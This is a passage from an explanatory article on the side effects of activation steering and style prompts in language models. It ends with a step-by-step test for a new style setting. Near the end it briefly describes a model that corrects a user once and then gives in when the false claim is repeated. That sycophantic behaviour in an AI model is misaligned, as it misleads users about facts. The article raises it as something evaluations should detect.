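In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards one behaviour at a time and had a judge score the answers on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour had significant side effects on about 22 to 33 others, or 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. A typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

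About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or terser. Word count accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so matching length would not have removed most of them.

Two styles could also affect each other in opposite ways. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between the two vectors can't predict this difference, because it has the same value in both cases. Cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

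That makes it doubtful that removing the overlap between vectors can isolate a trait. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this directly with the Big Five. Llama-3-8B scored 3.1 points higher on openness when they steered it up on that trait than when they steered it down, but it also scored 3.5 points lower on neuroticism. After they made all five vectors perpendicular to one another, the differences were still 2.9 and 3.0, and the text became less fluent. One judge model scored all the traits, so a halo effect may have inflated the links between them, but making the vectors perpendicular clearly didn't remove those links.

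Perpendicular vectors can still interact because later layers transform the activation. Suppose adding v = (1, 0) makes an answer warmer, and a later layer detects agreement along the perpendicular vector r = (0, 1). If the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.6), the warmth vector moves the activation 0.6 units towards agreement. Ong and colleagues used a version of this calculation, with the transformation estimated from unsteered text. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time.

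Some side effects are small even when two traits' vectors overlap a lot. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.60, but steering towards "nervous" changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering only under certain conditions often works about as well as constant steering, with fewer side effects. Similarly, the "selective empathy" prompt avoided most of the accuracy losses from constant warmth.

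### Is full independence even possible?

Some traits conflict by definition. A text can't be both very short and exhaustive, and a model can't stay impartial while arguing for one side. Other traits, such as "caring" and "empathetic", overlap in meaning. No training method can make either kind of pair independent.

Other traits often occur together but don't have to, and a counterexample can show this. If somebody can write a warm answer that firmly corrects a false belief, then warmth doesn't require agreement. The FIGS researchers' 50 pairs of replies include such answers. By Chang and colleagues' formulas, a text can also be hard to read without being formal.

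Cho and colleagues' repairs are also evidence that their traits are at least partly compatible. The longer prompt failed to repair the side trait in two of the 16 cases and pushed the target style below neutral in two. In at least 12 cases, then, it repaired the side trait without pushing the target style below neutral.

Two compatible traits may still be hard to fit into an answer of limited length. Cho and colleagues set target word counts, so a sentence of reassurance left less room for details. This limit may explain some of the drawbacks of their repairs, and a developer who allows longer answers might be able to keep more of both traits.

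Models can also struggle to combine traits that people can easily separate. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, when the prompt told Gemma 3 12B only how clear a story should be, its stories followed the requested level closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When the prompt also set a fixed level of politeness, the correlation fell to 0.35. A polite story doesn't have to be unclear, so a better model or method might avoid this loss.

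A style setting therefore cannot leave every other trait unchanged, but a developer rarely needs it to. Few people would mind if a friendly setting also made answers sound more caring, but they would mind if it changed medical facts or the assessment of a lease, which can stay the same in almost any tone. It is more useful to decide which traits must stay stable and how much change in each is acceptable.

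### A test for a new style setting

A developer can check a setting such as "be friendly" before releasing it:

1. Write a neutral system prompt and a copy that adds only the style request. Send the same user messages with both prompts, and sample at least five answers to each. Run the neutral prompt twice to see how much answers vary by chance.
2. Give both prompts the same target word count, based on the neutral answers. Then repeat the comparison without a word limit.
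3. Have a judge compare the answers on the target style and on several traits that should not change, such as professionalism, thoroughness and caution. Choose these traits in advance, randomise the order of the answers, and ask people to check a sample.
4. Ask factual questions in three versions: alone, with a user's false belief, and with a user's true belief. Score only whether the answer is right. The true beliefs are there to catch a model that has simply learned to disagree.
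5. Ask for positions on policy questions and personal dilemmas, and count the answers for, against and neutral. Include questions on which the neutral prompt leans in different directions.

The developer should also test how the model responds to requests it ought to refuse. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) recommends using several safety benchmarks, because persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. The paper is about steering, but the same check is easy to run on a prompt.

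To analyse the false-belief questions, the developer can calculate the share of wrong answers to each question under both prompts, subtract one from the other, and average the differences. With n questions, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences) ÷ √n

The result depends heavily on the number of questions. Suppose the measured error rate rises by 1 percentage point with the setting, the standard deviation is 30 points, and the developer will accept an increase of up to 4 points. With 200 questions, the margin of error is 4.2 points, so the true change could be from −3.2 to +5.2, and the setting hasn't passed. With 864 questions, the margin is 2 points and the range is −1 to +3, so it passes.

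Testing many traits will also produce some false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty unchanged traits will appear to have changed. Ong and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and a developer can also retest any apparent side effect on new questions. Adding a few longer conversations also helps, because a model may correct a user once and then give in when the user repeats the claim.

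If the setting fails the test, the easiest fix to try first is adding a phrase to the prompt, such as "but correct the user's mistakes". The developer then needs to run the whole test again, because the new phrase may make the answers less friendly or change a trait that had passed.
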